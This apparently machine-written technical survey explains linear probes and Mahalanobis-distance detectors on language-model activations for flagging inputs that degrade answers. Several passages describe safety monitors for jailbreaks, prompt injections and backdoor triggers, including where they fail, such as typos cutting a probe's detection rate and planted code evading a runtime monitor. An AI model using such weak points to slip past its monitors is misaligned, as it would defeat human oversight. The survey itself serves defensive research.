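# Linear probes on hidden activations for detecting input changes that degrade model outputs

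## What the probe reads and what it is asked to detect

A language model may answer a question correctly but get it wrong when the question contains a typo, is reworded, or follows an irrelevant sentence. Such changes are called surface perturbations, which are edits to an input's wording, spelling or format that should leave the task unchanged. A perturbation causes degradation when it makes the output measurably worse, for instance by turning a right answer wrong. The wrong answer usually reads as fluently as the right one, so the user gets no warning. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of degradation in the vectors that the model computes while it processes the input. Their least compute-intensive tool is the linear probe, a classifier or regressor that scores such a vector by a weighted sum of its coordinates. If the probe works, it can flag a damaging input before the model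 starts its answer.

### From text to activations

A tokenizer generally cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, before a language model processes it. Each token has an integer ID, which the model uses to look up a vector in a table (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025, *TokSuite*). Strings that were common in the text used to build the tokenizer mostly get their own token, and rare strings are split into pieces. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which becomes four tokens: O, str, ich, es. Misspellings are usually rare strings, though "teh" may have its own token if the tokenizer's developers used a lot of web text. Otherwise it is split, and the typo changes how many tokens the model receives as well as which ones.

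The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step, which works on one token at a time. Neither step replaces a token's vector. The layer computes an update and adds it:

h after the layer = h before the layer + the layer's update

Every layer reads from and adds to this running sum, called the residual stream. The idea goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vector the stream holds for one token at one layer is a hidden activation, or h. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, h has 4,096 coordinates, and a 20-token prompt produces 20 × 32 = 640 hidden activations. Whoever builds a probe has to choose among them. The chosen token is called the readout token. It is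 often the last token of the prompt, because attention in these models runs only backwards, so only the last token can draw on the whole prompt.

### From activation to score

A linear probe consists of a vector w, with one weight for each coordinate of h, and a constant b. Its score is

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and it raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold. Many builders also pass s through the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns it into a number between 0 and 1. They fit w and b beforehand, on activations with known labels. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the reason for the interest in such devices: the model computes its activations anyway, so the monitor costs only the arithmetic on top. They put the cost of their own probes, which are more elaborate than a single weighted sum, at less than a ten-thousandth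 of what a second language model would cost in the same job.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the question "What is the capital of France?" and a copy in which a typo changed "France" to "Crance". Up to the word "of", the two inputs have the same tokens and so the same activations at every layer. The activations differ at the typo, and attention carries the difference to later tokens. At the readout token, the activations for the two versions pointed 44.2° apart. This is a large angle, since two different prompts in the same work were 34.6° apart on average at the model's last layer. The model still replied that the user probably meant France and that the capital was Paris.

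A probe's response to such a shift depends on its weights. In an invented example with three-coordinate activations, the clean question gives h = (2, 3, 6) and the misspelt one gives h′ = (3, 6, 2). Both vectors have length 7, and the angle between them is about 43°. The displacement is δ = h′ − h = (1, 3, −4). A probe with w = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and b = −3.5 scores the clean question at −1 and the misspelt one at +1, so with a threshold of 0 it flags only the misspelt question. A probe with w = (1, 1, 1) gives both questions the same score. In general, the score changes by exactly w·δ, so a displacement of any length perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged.

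### Three targets

Whether that alarm was correct depends on what the builder wanted to detect, and the literature uses "flagging bad inputs" for three different detection targets.

One possible target is whether someone edited the input. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026) fits a linear probe that labels individual tokens as corrupted or clean. For the "Crance" question, the right label is "edited". A second target is whether the input will produce a worse output. Here the right label is "no", since the model still said Paris. The third is whether the user means harm. Kramár and colleagues built their probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and David and colleagues aimed theirs at prompt injections, jailbreaks and other unsafe requests. This label doesn't depend on spelling, so a question about capitals is harmless even with typos, and a request for a phishing email is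 harmful even when perfectly typed. In this line of work, typos matter because they can make the probe misclassify a prompt, whether or not they worsen the model's answer. Results on malicious prompts therefore show how linear probes behave under typos, but they are not evidence that a probe can detect degradation.

The labels "edited" and "degraded" are easier to confuse because they overlap, though the overlap may be small. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU, kept the 399 that Qwen3-32B answered correctly, and tested it on six rewrites of each. Of the 2,394 rewrites, 193 (about 8%) changed the model's answer from right to wrong.

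| | Degraded | Not degraded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 193 | 2,201 | 2,394 |
| Not edited | 0 | 399 | 399 |

(The zero is by construction, because the count included only questions whose clean answer was correct.) A perfect detector of edits would catch all 193 failures. It would also flag 2,201 of the 2,600 harmless inputs, or 85%, and only 8% of its alarms would be justified. It could not separate harmful edits from harmless ones, because it would give every edited input the same score.

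A detector of input changes looks better at predicting failure when the changes are harsher. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) reports on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. It completed 57 of 100 episodes with a clear view and 17 of 100 with part of the view blocked. A perfect detector of blocked views would catch 83 of the 126 failures and raise 17 false alarms among the 74 successes, a respectable result for a detector with no direct information about failure. A probe evaluated on a mixture of light and heavy corruption can therefore rank failures well merely by registering how much corruption there is. In part of *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) guard against this by training and testing within one corruption rate at a time. They also fit separate probes for corruption and failure,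 and found that corruption was almost perfectly detectable but failure only moderately so.

### Scores that need the clean counterpart

In a laboratory, the researcher makes the perturbed input from a clean one and can run both, so the displacement δ is easy to compute. So are the angle between the two activations and any other score computed from the pair. These are paired scores. The probe score w·h + b is unpaired because it needs only the activation of the input being checked.

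A deployed monitor usually has to rely on unpaired scores, because the user sends only one version of the prompt. If a clean version were available, the model could run on that instead, and the monitor would be unnecessary. A spelling corrector might reconstruct the clean version for simple typos, but a paraphrase has no earlier wording to recover. Garg and Beck also separate paired from unpaired scores. They use the cosine between clean and corrupted activations to study why models fail, but for deployment they propose a linear probe on the corrupted prompt alone. Some of Hu and colleagues' measurements require the correct answer as well as the clean input, and they state that such results are not evidence for a detector that works without clean references or labels.

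An unpaired score can still compare an input with normal inputs in general. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an activation lies from the mean of a reference set. Training an unpaired probe may well require pairs, since to label an input "degraded" someone has to run both the original and changed versions and check the answers, but they do this once, before deployment.

### Kinds of perturbation

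Most of the edits in this literature belong to one of five kinds, here applied to the same question.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Character | What is the capital of Crance? |
| Word (deleted or replaced) | What the capital of France? |
| Paraphrase | Which city is France's capital? |
| Added tokens | Lyon lies on two rivers. What is the capital of France? |
| Token order | What the is capital of France? |

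Severity varies widely within a kind of change. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, replace words with dictionary synonyms in one condition and with random words in another. If a random word replaces "capital", the original task is gone, so a changed answer no longer counts against the model. Garg and Beck try to prevent this by leaving the answer choices unchanged, along with the words that give the answer when the model has to find it in a passage. Published rewrites may also change the task. Hu and colleagues had an AI-assisted audit check a sample of theirs under a strict criterion, and it rejected every example from three of the six families as no longer the same task. They treat those labels as preliminary. Still, some of what the literature counts as degradation may be a reasonable answer to a changed question.

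The kind of edit also determines which paired scores are possible. Swapping or shuffling tokens keeps their number constant, so a researcher can compare the two versions position by position. Typos and paraphrases often change the number of tokens, so the fifth token of one version may not correspond to the fifth token of the other. Comparing only the last token of each prompt avoids this problem.

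### How to tell whether a detector works

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives two degrading inputs the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The degrading input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a degrading and a harmless input, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

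An alarm needs a threshold, and AUROC is computed without choosing one. Researchers therefore usually fix the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs that set off the alarm, and report the true positive rate (TPR), the share of positives caught. If 10 of 1,000 harmless inputs and 60 of 100 degrading inputs exceed the threshold, the TPR at 1% FPR is 60%. TPR at a fixed FPR can fall sharply while AUROC barely changes. In experiments by David and colleagues, a handful of typos per message lowered the AUROC of a probe for malicious prompts only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Even a 1% FPR may produce too many false alarms when positives are rare. In a stream of 10,000 inputs of which 100 degrade the output, a detector with a 60% TPR at this FPR would catch 60 and raise 99 false alarms.

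These figures are meaningful only when measured on held-out data, which the builder did not use to fit the probe. With 4,096 weights and a constant, a linear probe can in general perfectly separate any 4,097 activations under any labels, including labels assigned by coin toss. The choice of what to hold out also matters. If five rewrites of a question are in the training data and the sixth is in the test, a probe can score well by detecting that the question is hard. Hu and colleagues hold out both questions and a type of rewrite. They fit each probe on about 320 questions under five types of rewrite, then test it on the other 80 or so under the sixth. When David and colleagues test their linear probe on a dataset absent from training, instead of on a random split of their 29 datasets, its AUROC drops from 0.998 to an average of 0.81. Performance on perturbations, datasets or models not used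 in fitting is called transfer, and a deployed monitor would depend on it.

Researchers disagree about what to measure in the activations. Some treat a damaging input as an abnormal one and measure how far its activations are from normal ones. Others hold that only movement in particular directions does harm, so they fit a direction to labelled examples and score an input by its projection, the component of its activation along that direction. Hu and colleagues combine three quantities: the answer margin on the clean question (the score of the correct option minus that of its strongest competitor), the length of the displacement, and the gain, which is the factor by which a group of layers stretches or shrinks that displacement. Researchers also disagree about whether a large internal shift means a worse output, which the "Crance" example already puts in doubt. Other disputes concern which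 token the probe should read, when a probe transfers, and whether it adds anything to simpler signals such as the model's confidence in its answer.

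## Detection by distance from normal activations

A researcher can build a distance detector without any examples of failures. They run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand ordinary inputs, store the activations at a chosen layer and readout token, and summarise the region where those activations lie. A new input's score is the distance between its activation and that region.

The main attraction of a distance detector is that it doesn't require examples of failures or a list of known perturbations. Failures are hard to collect because most input changes are harmless, as Hu and colleagues found with their rewrites. A probe trained on the few failures available may also learn only what those failures have in common and miss other kinds of damage. The builder of a distance detector can set the alarm threshold from ordinary inputs alone, by choosing the distance that 1% of them exceed.

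There is also some reason to expect this method to work, because training adjusts a model's weights on the activations that ordinary text produces. If an input pushes the activations outside that range, the later layers have to process vectors unlike any in training, and errors seem more likely there. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) start from a similar hypothesis in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Mechanistic anomaly detection means trying to detect unusual behaviour from a model's internals, without assuming in advance what triggers it. Unusual activations may not indicate worse answers, and most of the experiments below don't directly test whether they do.

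### The Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean (straight-line) distance from the mean treats all directions equally. But activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a shift of 10 may be common in one direction and very rare in another. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring distance in standard deviations.

Let μ be the mean of the reference activations and Σ their covariance matrix, whose diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate and whose other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together. With a single coordinate, the natural score is the squared z-score, (h − μ)²/σ². With several uncorrelated coordinates, one can add up the squared z-scores. Real coordinates are correlated, so a plain sum would count their shared variation more than once. The remedy is to rotate the axes. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions v₁,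 v₂, … along which the reference activations are uncorrelated, ordered from the largest variance λ₁ to the smallest. The coordinates of an activation on these axes are cᵢ = vᵢ·(h − μ), and the sum of their squared z-scores over all D dimensions is

d² = c₁²/λ₁ + c₂²/λ₂ + … + c_D²/λ_D

In matrix form, Σ = VΛVᵀ, where the columns of V are the directions vᵢ and the diagonal of Λ holds the variances. Hence Σ⁻¹ = VΛ⁻¹Vᵀ, and the sum becomes

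d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Each cᵢ is the score of a linear probe with weights vᵢ. The distance squares these scores before adding them, so it isn't a linear probe, and it rises whichever way the activation moves away from normal.

Probability theory leads to the same formula. If normal activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the density at h is (2π)^(−D/2) |Σ|^(−1/2) e^(−d²/2), and therefore

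−log p(h) = d²/2 + (D/2) log 2π + ½ log |Σ|

The last two terms are the same for every input, so ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the Gaussian.

Summing over thousands of directions can hide a large shift in one of them. Under the Gaussian assumption, each term of the sum averages 1, so in a model with 4,096 coordinates an ordinary activation has a d² of about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. Suppose a perturbation moves activations by ten standard deviations along only one direction. That adds about 100 to d², hardly more than the normal spread, and gives an AUROC of only about 0.78. A probe that read just that direction would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but its builder would have to choose the direction in advance, which a distance detector doesn't require.

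### More dimensions than samples

Computing d² requires inverting the covariance matrix Σ, but the reference set is often too small for Σ to be invertible. For example, 200 activations span at most 199 dimensions after their mean is subtracted. In a 4,096-dimensional space, this leaves at least 3,897 directions with zero measured variance, so computing d² would mean dividing by zero. Even an ordinary new activation will almost certainly have some component in those directions. Collecting slightly more samples than dimensions doesn't help much, because the smallest variances are still underestimated and trivial movements along those directions produce very large distances.

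Builders therefore regularise Σ. One common way is shrinkage, which mixes the measured matrix with a featureless one:

Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ + α m I

Here I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance over all coordinates, and α lies between 0 and 1. If the measured variances are 100 and 0 and α is 0.1, then m is 50 and the shrunk variances are 95 and 5. Movement in the second direction still adds more to the distance than equal movement in the first, but the amount is now finite. The Ledoit–Wolf method uses the data to estimate the α that should bring the shrunk matrix closest to the true covariance matrix. A cruder alternative keeps only the diagonal of Σ and so treats the coordinates as uncorrelated.

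Ignoring correlations between coordinates can make a detector less accurate. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fitted Gaussians to the activations of three older language models and tested them on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They counted a pair as correct if the unacceptable sentence got the higher score. On RoBERTa, the detector was right on 83.0% of pairs with the full covariance matrix, 75.5% with a diagonal matrix, and 75.2% with one variance shared by all coordinates, which amounts to using Euclidean distance. They had enough samples to estimate the full matrix because they used every token as a sample. A thousand sentences of about 15 tokens gave them some 15,000 activations for a model with 768 coordinates, whereas a monitor that reads only the last token gets one sample per prompt.

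### Scores from principal components

PCA also offers ways to avoid inverting Σ altogether. Take the first k directions, those with the largest variance, as the columns of a matrix V_k. One can then split h − μ into a part inside the subspace they span and a part outside it, and score either:

inside = ‖V_kᵀ(h − μ)‖

residual = ‖(h − μ) − V_k V_kᵀ(h − μ)‖

The squares of the two add up to the squared Euclidean distance. A third option is the angle between the activation and the leading direction.

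A two-dimensional example shows how much these scores can disagree. The mean is 0 and Σ = diag(100, 1), so normal activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The points to compare are (10, 0) and (0, 4), with k = 1.

| Score | (10, 0) | (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 10 | 4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1 | 4 |
| Inside the top component | 10 | 0 |
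| Residual | 0 | 4 |
| Angle from the top component | 0° | 90° |

The first point is only one standard deviation from the mean, while the second is four. Euclidean distance wrongly ranks the first point as more abnormal, and the score inside the top component is zero for the second. The residual detects the second point, but it would be zero at (50, 0), which is five standard deviations out along the first axis. Using the residual alone therefore assumes that damage shows up in directions where normal text hardly varies.

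Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, relies on the angle. The method, called LatentBiopsy, takes the last-token activations of 200 safe prompts and finds their leading component c, scaled to length 1. For each prompt it computes

θ = arccos(h·c / ‖h‖)

It then fits a one-dimensional Gaussian to the 200 angles and scores a new prompt by −log p(θ), which rises as θ moves away from the mean angle in either direction. The angle doesn't depend on the length of h. Llorente-Saguer counts this as an advantage because residual stream vectors grow longer with depth as the layers add their updates. Since each prompt contributes a single number, the method doesn't need to invert a covariance matrix.

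Llorente-Saguer aimed to detect harmful requests rather than degraded answers. On six versions of two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters, the AUROC for harmful against ordinary prompts ranged from 0.937 to 0.964. But the precision figures imply that a threshold that catches 90% of harmful prompts also flags 7% to 13% of ordinary ones. Fitting the method requires no harmful examples, but Llorente-Saguer chose the layer by its AUROC on the harmful evaluation prompts. This choice probably matters little, as the AUROC varied by less than 0.08 between layers. A larger concern is that all 520 harmful prompts came from one dataset and the ordinary ones from another, so part of the separation may reflect how the two sets are phrased.

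Llorente-Saguer also reports that harmful prompts lie at larger angles than ordinary ones in one model family (1.80 against 1.17 radians) and at smaller angles in the other (1.34 against 1.82), and gives this as the reason for scoring deviations in both directions. The reversal may only reflect an arbitrary choice of sign, because PCA leaves the sign of c undetermined and replacing c with −c turns θ into π − θ. Flipping the sign for the second family would give 1.80 against 1.32, similar to the first. Scoring in both directions is the right precaution whether or not this explains the reversal.

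### Which changes register as abnormal

Even a well-estimated distance responds to only some changes, and its response depends heavily on the layer. Li and colleagues assembled 12 sets of sentence pairs from BLiMP and seven psycholinguistic studies, with an anomaly in one sentence of each pair. At each of the 12 layers, they measured how much higher the anomalous sentence scored than its partner, relative to the spread of that difference. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors ("won't eating the food") raised the score from layers 3 and 4 onwards, while mismatches in meaning ("won't bake the food", said of cats) mostly did so only from layer 9. One set of these mismatches raised the score early, so Li and colleagues are cautious about drawing the line between grammar and meaning. In the other two models, BERT and XLNet, only the grammatical errors stood out.

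Sentences that were only implausible produced no gap at any layer. In one set, the odd sentences have prosecutors accusing sheriffs, rather than defendants, of a crime. The distance at RoBERTa's best layer picked out the odd sentence in 48.5% of pairs, which is about chance, even though the model's output word probabilities were higher for the usual sentence in 93.9% of them. All these comparisons are also easier than a monitor's task, because each anomalous sentence is compared only with its near-identical partner and not with ordinary text in general.

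In the lower layers, the score mostly tracked how rare a token was. Common tokens lay near the centre of the Gaussian and rare ones at its edge, but this effect faded towards the upper layers. If current models behave similarly, an early-layer detector would flag a typo that introduces rare tokens even if the typo didn't damage the answer, and it might miss a damaging paraphrase that uses common words.

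Experiments on newer models had a related problem. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The group fitted detectors on a reference set of easy Alice questions and tested whether they flagged hard Bob questions. The average AUROC was 0.95, but the word "Bob" never occurred in the reference set, so a detector could get a perfect score by picking up on the name alone. When EleutherAI gave each role a set of names and kept the test names out of the reference set, the original method did significantly worse.

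Johnston and colleagues extended this to 16 names for each role and two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On Mistral, the extra names made Mahalanobis detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition. The average AUROC with the extra names was 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama, but results varied by task. Detection was strong on arithmetic. Llama had learnt to treat the two roles differently when answering questions about city populations and when judging sentiment, yet the average AUROC across detectors was 0.494 for city populations and 0.528 for sentiment.

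Bob's rule of thumb sometimes gives the right answer, so the two roles agree on some questions. If distance tracked errors, the detector should do better on the questions where the rule is wrong and the roles disagree, but it did slightly worse on them. The AUROC was 0.828 where the roles agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed on Mistral, and 0.750 and 0.712 on Llama. The Mahalanobis score was evidently responding to the role, or to whatever the model does differently in that role, and not to the quality of the answer.

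EleutherAI's plots show how harmless differences interfere with detection. Midway through Mistral's layers, activations for the population questions separated by role along the first principal component and by difficulty along the second, with the easy reference questions on one side and ordinary hard questions on the other. A Mahalanobis distance combines both differences. Restricting it to the top components lowered EleutherAI's average AUROC on Mistral from 0.871 to 0.796, apparently because some of the useful signal lay in directions of low variance, like the point (0, 4) above. EleutherAI's update and the paper by Johnston and colleagues give different averages for this model, so only comparisons within each source are safe.

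Performance is uneven on other datasets too. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) compared 25 anomaly detection methods on 5,200 labelled traces from systems of cooperating language-model agents. The methods relied heavily on labelled examples and performed poorly on subtle anomalies and when the underlying model changed. Flagging a perturbed prompt is a different task, but these results give little reason to expect a detector that works everywhere without labels.

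### From a distance to an alarm

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, built a complete monitor that needs only 200 clean prompts. It avoids both the choice of a layer and the huge covariance matrix. For every layer they take the update u that it adds at the last prompt token, and compare it with that layer's usual updates, using a diagonal Σ:

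s² = ((u₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + … + ((u_D − μ_D)/σ_D)²

They convert each layer's s into a z-score so that layers with naturally large values don't dominate. This gives a vector z with one number per layer, or 32 for Llama-3-8B. The final score is the Mahalanobis distance √(zᵀPz), where P is the inverse of z's covariance matrix after Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. The only full matrix they have to estimate is therefore 32 × 32. They use shrinkage because they found that even this estimate would be unreliable with 200 samples. Because the distance accounts for how the layers' scores usually vary together, it can detect a moderate deviation spread over many layers even when no single layer's score stands out.

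The 200 prompts used for fitting lie closer to their own mean than new prompts will, so a threshold set on their scores would be too low and cause too many false alarms. Min and colleagues therefore leave out each prompt in turn, refit the last step on the other 199, and score the one left out. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores, which should give a false positive rate of 10%.

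They tested the monitor on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They mainly aimed to detect backdoors, where someone has trained the model to give a chosen bad response whenever a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the monitor missed fewer than 1% of triggered prompts on average. On Llama-3-8B it missed 4.2%, or 9.4% including a backdoored model that also misbehaved on clean inputs. The monitor also flagged every prompt in which the researchers had planted an unrelated instruction in plain text. When the planted material was code and the task was answering questions about code, it flagged only 43% on Llama-3, evidently because planted material is harder to detect when it resembles the rest of the prompt.

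A backdoor trigger resembles an extreme damaging perturbation in that a small change to the input has a large effect on the output. Unlike a change such as "Crance", though, it has this effect because an attacker trained the model to react strongly to it. Min and colleagues say that their score detects a consistent displacement but not an increase in scatter, and that monitoring for factual errors would need a different version.

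The false positive rate exceeded the planned 10%, averaging between 12.5% and 15.7% in the backdoor tests and reaching 22% in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Min and colleagues' system returns a safe fallback message when it flags an input, so even at 12.5%, one ordinary request in eight would get that message instead of an answer.

### Distance from correct answers

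The detectors described so far take their reference activations from ordinary or trusted inputs. Taking them instead from inputs that the model handled correctly makes the score a more direct measure of degradation. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) does this for templates, which are problems with blanks for names, numbers and other details. One template asks how long someone needs to peel and sauté a given quantity of food. Every way of filling in the blanks calls for the same solution steps. The researchers took 100 templates from each of three collections, on school mathematics, finance and engineering, and generated 1,000 variations of each template.

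For every template they gathered up to 200 variations that the model had answered correctly. They averaged the activations over all tokens of the model's written response, at a layer about two-thirds of the way up, and fitted a Gaussian to these averages. The score of another variation is the squared Mahalanobis distance of its response from that Gaussian. Here are the AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones within a template, for Llama-3.1-8B:

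| Score | Mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the response | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Fewest word edits to a correct response | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the prompt's token vectors | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Across three Llama models, the first score ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, which is the best evidence here that distance from normal activations can predict wrong answers. But this score can't give an early warning, because the model has to write its whole response first. By then, the second score, which only compares texts, does nearly as well. It counts the words, numbers and operators that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the response into the nearest correct one, relative to the response's length.

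The third score needs only the prompt, and it performs close to chance. Mondorf and colleagues used it as a filter that takes little compute, and it is a very weak version of the idea. It averages the prompt's token embeddings before the first layer. Attention has not yet been applied to them, and averaging ignores word order, so "What the is capital of France?" gets the same score as the clean question. It is still unknown how well a distance based on the prompt's middle-layer activations would predict errors.

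The variations also change more than the surface form of the problems, since new numbers change the correct answer and some make the arithmetic harder. This hardly matters for stress-testing a model before release, where the distance proved useful. When Mondorf and colleagues searched for variations with a high score, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on those they explored was 17.6% lower than on the original problems, compared with a 9.7% drop on the same number of random variations.

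### When normal text forms several clusters

All the Gaussian scores assume that normal activations form a single cluster. A general-purpose model receives code, recipes, poems and questions in many languages, so there is little reason to expect this. Suppose that normal activations form two clusters of equal size along some direction, centred on −10 and +10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to both has mean 0 and a standard deviation of about 10. An activation at 0 then gets a distance of zero, the most normal score possible, although it is ten standard deviations from the centre of either cluster.

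Li and colleagues found such clusters, with rare tokens occupying a different region from common ones. This is probably why rarity influenced their scores so much. In EleutherAI's plots, the first-layer activations for the population questions also formed distinct groups, which did not match the role, the difficulty or the answer.

One solution is to fit each cluster separately, with its own mean, and score an activation by its distance to the nearest cluster. The activation at 0 in the example would then score 10. Mondorf and colleagues in effect do this by fitting one Gaussian per template. Separate fits leave fewer samples for estimating each covariance matrix, which makes shrinkage more important unless all clusters share one matrix. Someone has to supply the classes in either case.

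A mixture of Gaussians finds the clusters by itself, but Li and colleagues gained little from it. Accuracy on BLiMP rose from 83.0% with one Gaussian to 84.9% with eight, then fell to 82.7% with sixteen. The local outlier factor doesn't assume a Gaussian. It measures whether an activation lies in a sparser neighbourhood than its nearest neighbours do. Johnston and colleagues found it slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance on both models (0.846 against 0.816 on Mistral, 0.762 against 0.741 on Llama). In EleutherAI's update it was slightly worse, at 0.846 against 0.871. The single Gaussian's failure to model clusters may be a real defect, but it doesn't seem to be what limited detection on these benchmarks.

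A relative distance takes another route. It subtracts the distance from a second Gaussian, fitted to a broad background of text:

d²_relative = d²(from the reference set) − d²(from the background)

Variation common to all text contributes to both terms and largely cancels, leaving the variation specific to the reference set. Johnston and colleagues tried a simplified version of this idea in preliminary experiments, but it did worse than the plain distance and they dropped it.

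In practice, the same problem arises in choosing what to calibrate on. Min and colleagues found that 200 general instruction prompts were inadequate for email or questions about code, so they had to calibrate on examples from each domain. The operator of an email assistant can easily collect such examples, but a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of domains to collect them from.

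## Detection by projection on a trained direction

A distance detector ignores which way an activation has moved. Suppose that normal activations have two coordinates, with mean (0, 0) and the identity matrix as their covariance, and that answers get worse only when an activation moves along u = (0, 1). One perturbation moves an activation from the mean by (3, 0), and another moves it by (0, 3). With unit covariance the Mahalanobis distance is just the length of the displacement, so both score 3. Their projections on u differ:

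u·(3, 0) = 0

u·(0, 3) = 3

Only the second perturbation does damage, and the projection is the only measure that distinguishes the two. A displacement of (0, −3) also has a distance of 3, but it moves the activation away from the harmful side and might make the answer more reliable.

There is a general reason to expect something similar in a real model. Later layers compute the output from h, so let q(h) be some smooth measure of its quality, such as the probability of the right answer. For a small displacement δ,

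q(h + δ) ≈ q(h) + g·δ

where the gradient g holds the rate at which q changes with each coordinate. A small displacement perpendicular to g changes almost nothing, and one of the same length along −g does the most damage. In 4,096 dimensions, a displacement in a random direction typically has a component along g of only 1/64 of its length. Most ways of moving an activation should therefore be nearly harmless, which would explain why so few edits change the answer.

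The argument is incomplete because g depends on h, so the harmful direction may differ between inputs. A trained probe applies the same w to every input. It can work only if the harmful directions are similar, or if damaging inputs share some other property that a weighted sum can detect.

Training a direction requires labelled examples, which a distance detector doesn't need, and the labels determine what the direction detects. If the two classes are clean and perturbed versions of the same prompts, the difference between their means is the average displacement of the activations, and the probe detects edits. To detect degradation, the builder must contrast perturbed inputs that degraded the output with perturbed inputs that didn't.

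### From class means to the linear discriminant

Let μ₀ be the mean activation of the harmless inputs and μ₁ that of the damaging ones. The simplest trained direction is the difference between them:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The projection on this direction is closely related to Euclidean distance. Multiplying out the squares gives

‖h − μ₀‖² − ‖h − μ₁‖² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)·h + constant

so ranking inputs by w·h is the same as ranking them by how much closer they lie to the damaging mean than to the harmless one.

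As with distance from normal, Euclidean length gives too much weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. The remedy is also the same. Let Σ now be the covariance within the classes, assumed equal for both, and let d₀ and d₁ be the Mahalanobis distances from the two means. Then

d₀² − d₁² = (h − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₀) − (h − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ₁)

The term hᵀΣ⁻¹h occurs in both distances and cancels. What remains is linear in h:

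d₀² − d₁² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

The direction is therefore

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

which statisticians call the linear discriminant. It is a relative distance in which the second Gaussian describes damaging inputs instead of background text. A builder who has no damaging examples, and so no μ₁, is left with d₀² alone, the ordinary Mahalanobis score. One who sets Σ to the identity matrix gets back the difference of means.

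Correcting the difference of means for the covariance can raise AUROC substantially. For two Gaussian classes with shared covariance Σ = diag(100, 1) and means that differ by (5, 2), the difference of means, w = (5, 2), has an AUROC of 0.66. It relies mainly on the first coordinate, where the gap of 5 is small beside the standard deviation of 10. The discriminant divides each coordinate of the difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives w = (0.05, 2) and an AUROC of 0.93. No other score does better for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*.

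Inverting Σ runs into the familiar shortage of samples, and Sadeghi and Becker deal with it by adding a constant λ to every variance:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

When λ is very large, Σ has little effect and w_λ points along the difference of means. As λ falls towards zero, w_λ approaches the discriminant, provided that Σ has an inverse. Intermediate values of λ give a continuous range of probes, and the builder can choose λ by testing on held-out examples. Up to scale, this regularization is the shrinkage that builders of distance detectors use.

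Having few damaging examples also makes the estimated means less accurate. Suppose a builder has 193 damaging and 2,201 harmless inputs, matching the counts of rewrites in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and that activations have 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1. If the true means are 2 apart, projecting on the true direction gives an AUROC of 0.92. But the sampling error in the estimated difference between the means has a length of about 4.8, more than twice the true difference, and projecting on the estimated direction gives an AUROC of only about 0.71. Real activations are correlated, so these figures are only a rough guide.

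### Logistic and ridge regression

Logistic regression doesn't use the means or Σ explicitly. It takes the logistic function of w·h + b as the probability p that an input is damaging, and chooses w and b to minimise the sum over all examples of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for damaging inputs and 0 for harmless ones. The influence of each example on the fit is proportional to its error, p − y. Examples that the probe already classifies confidently and correctly therefore count for little, while those near the boundary count for a lot. The mean, by contrast, weights all examples in a class equally.

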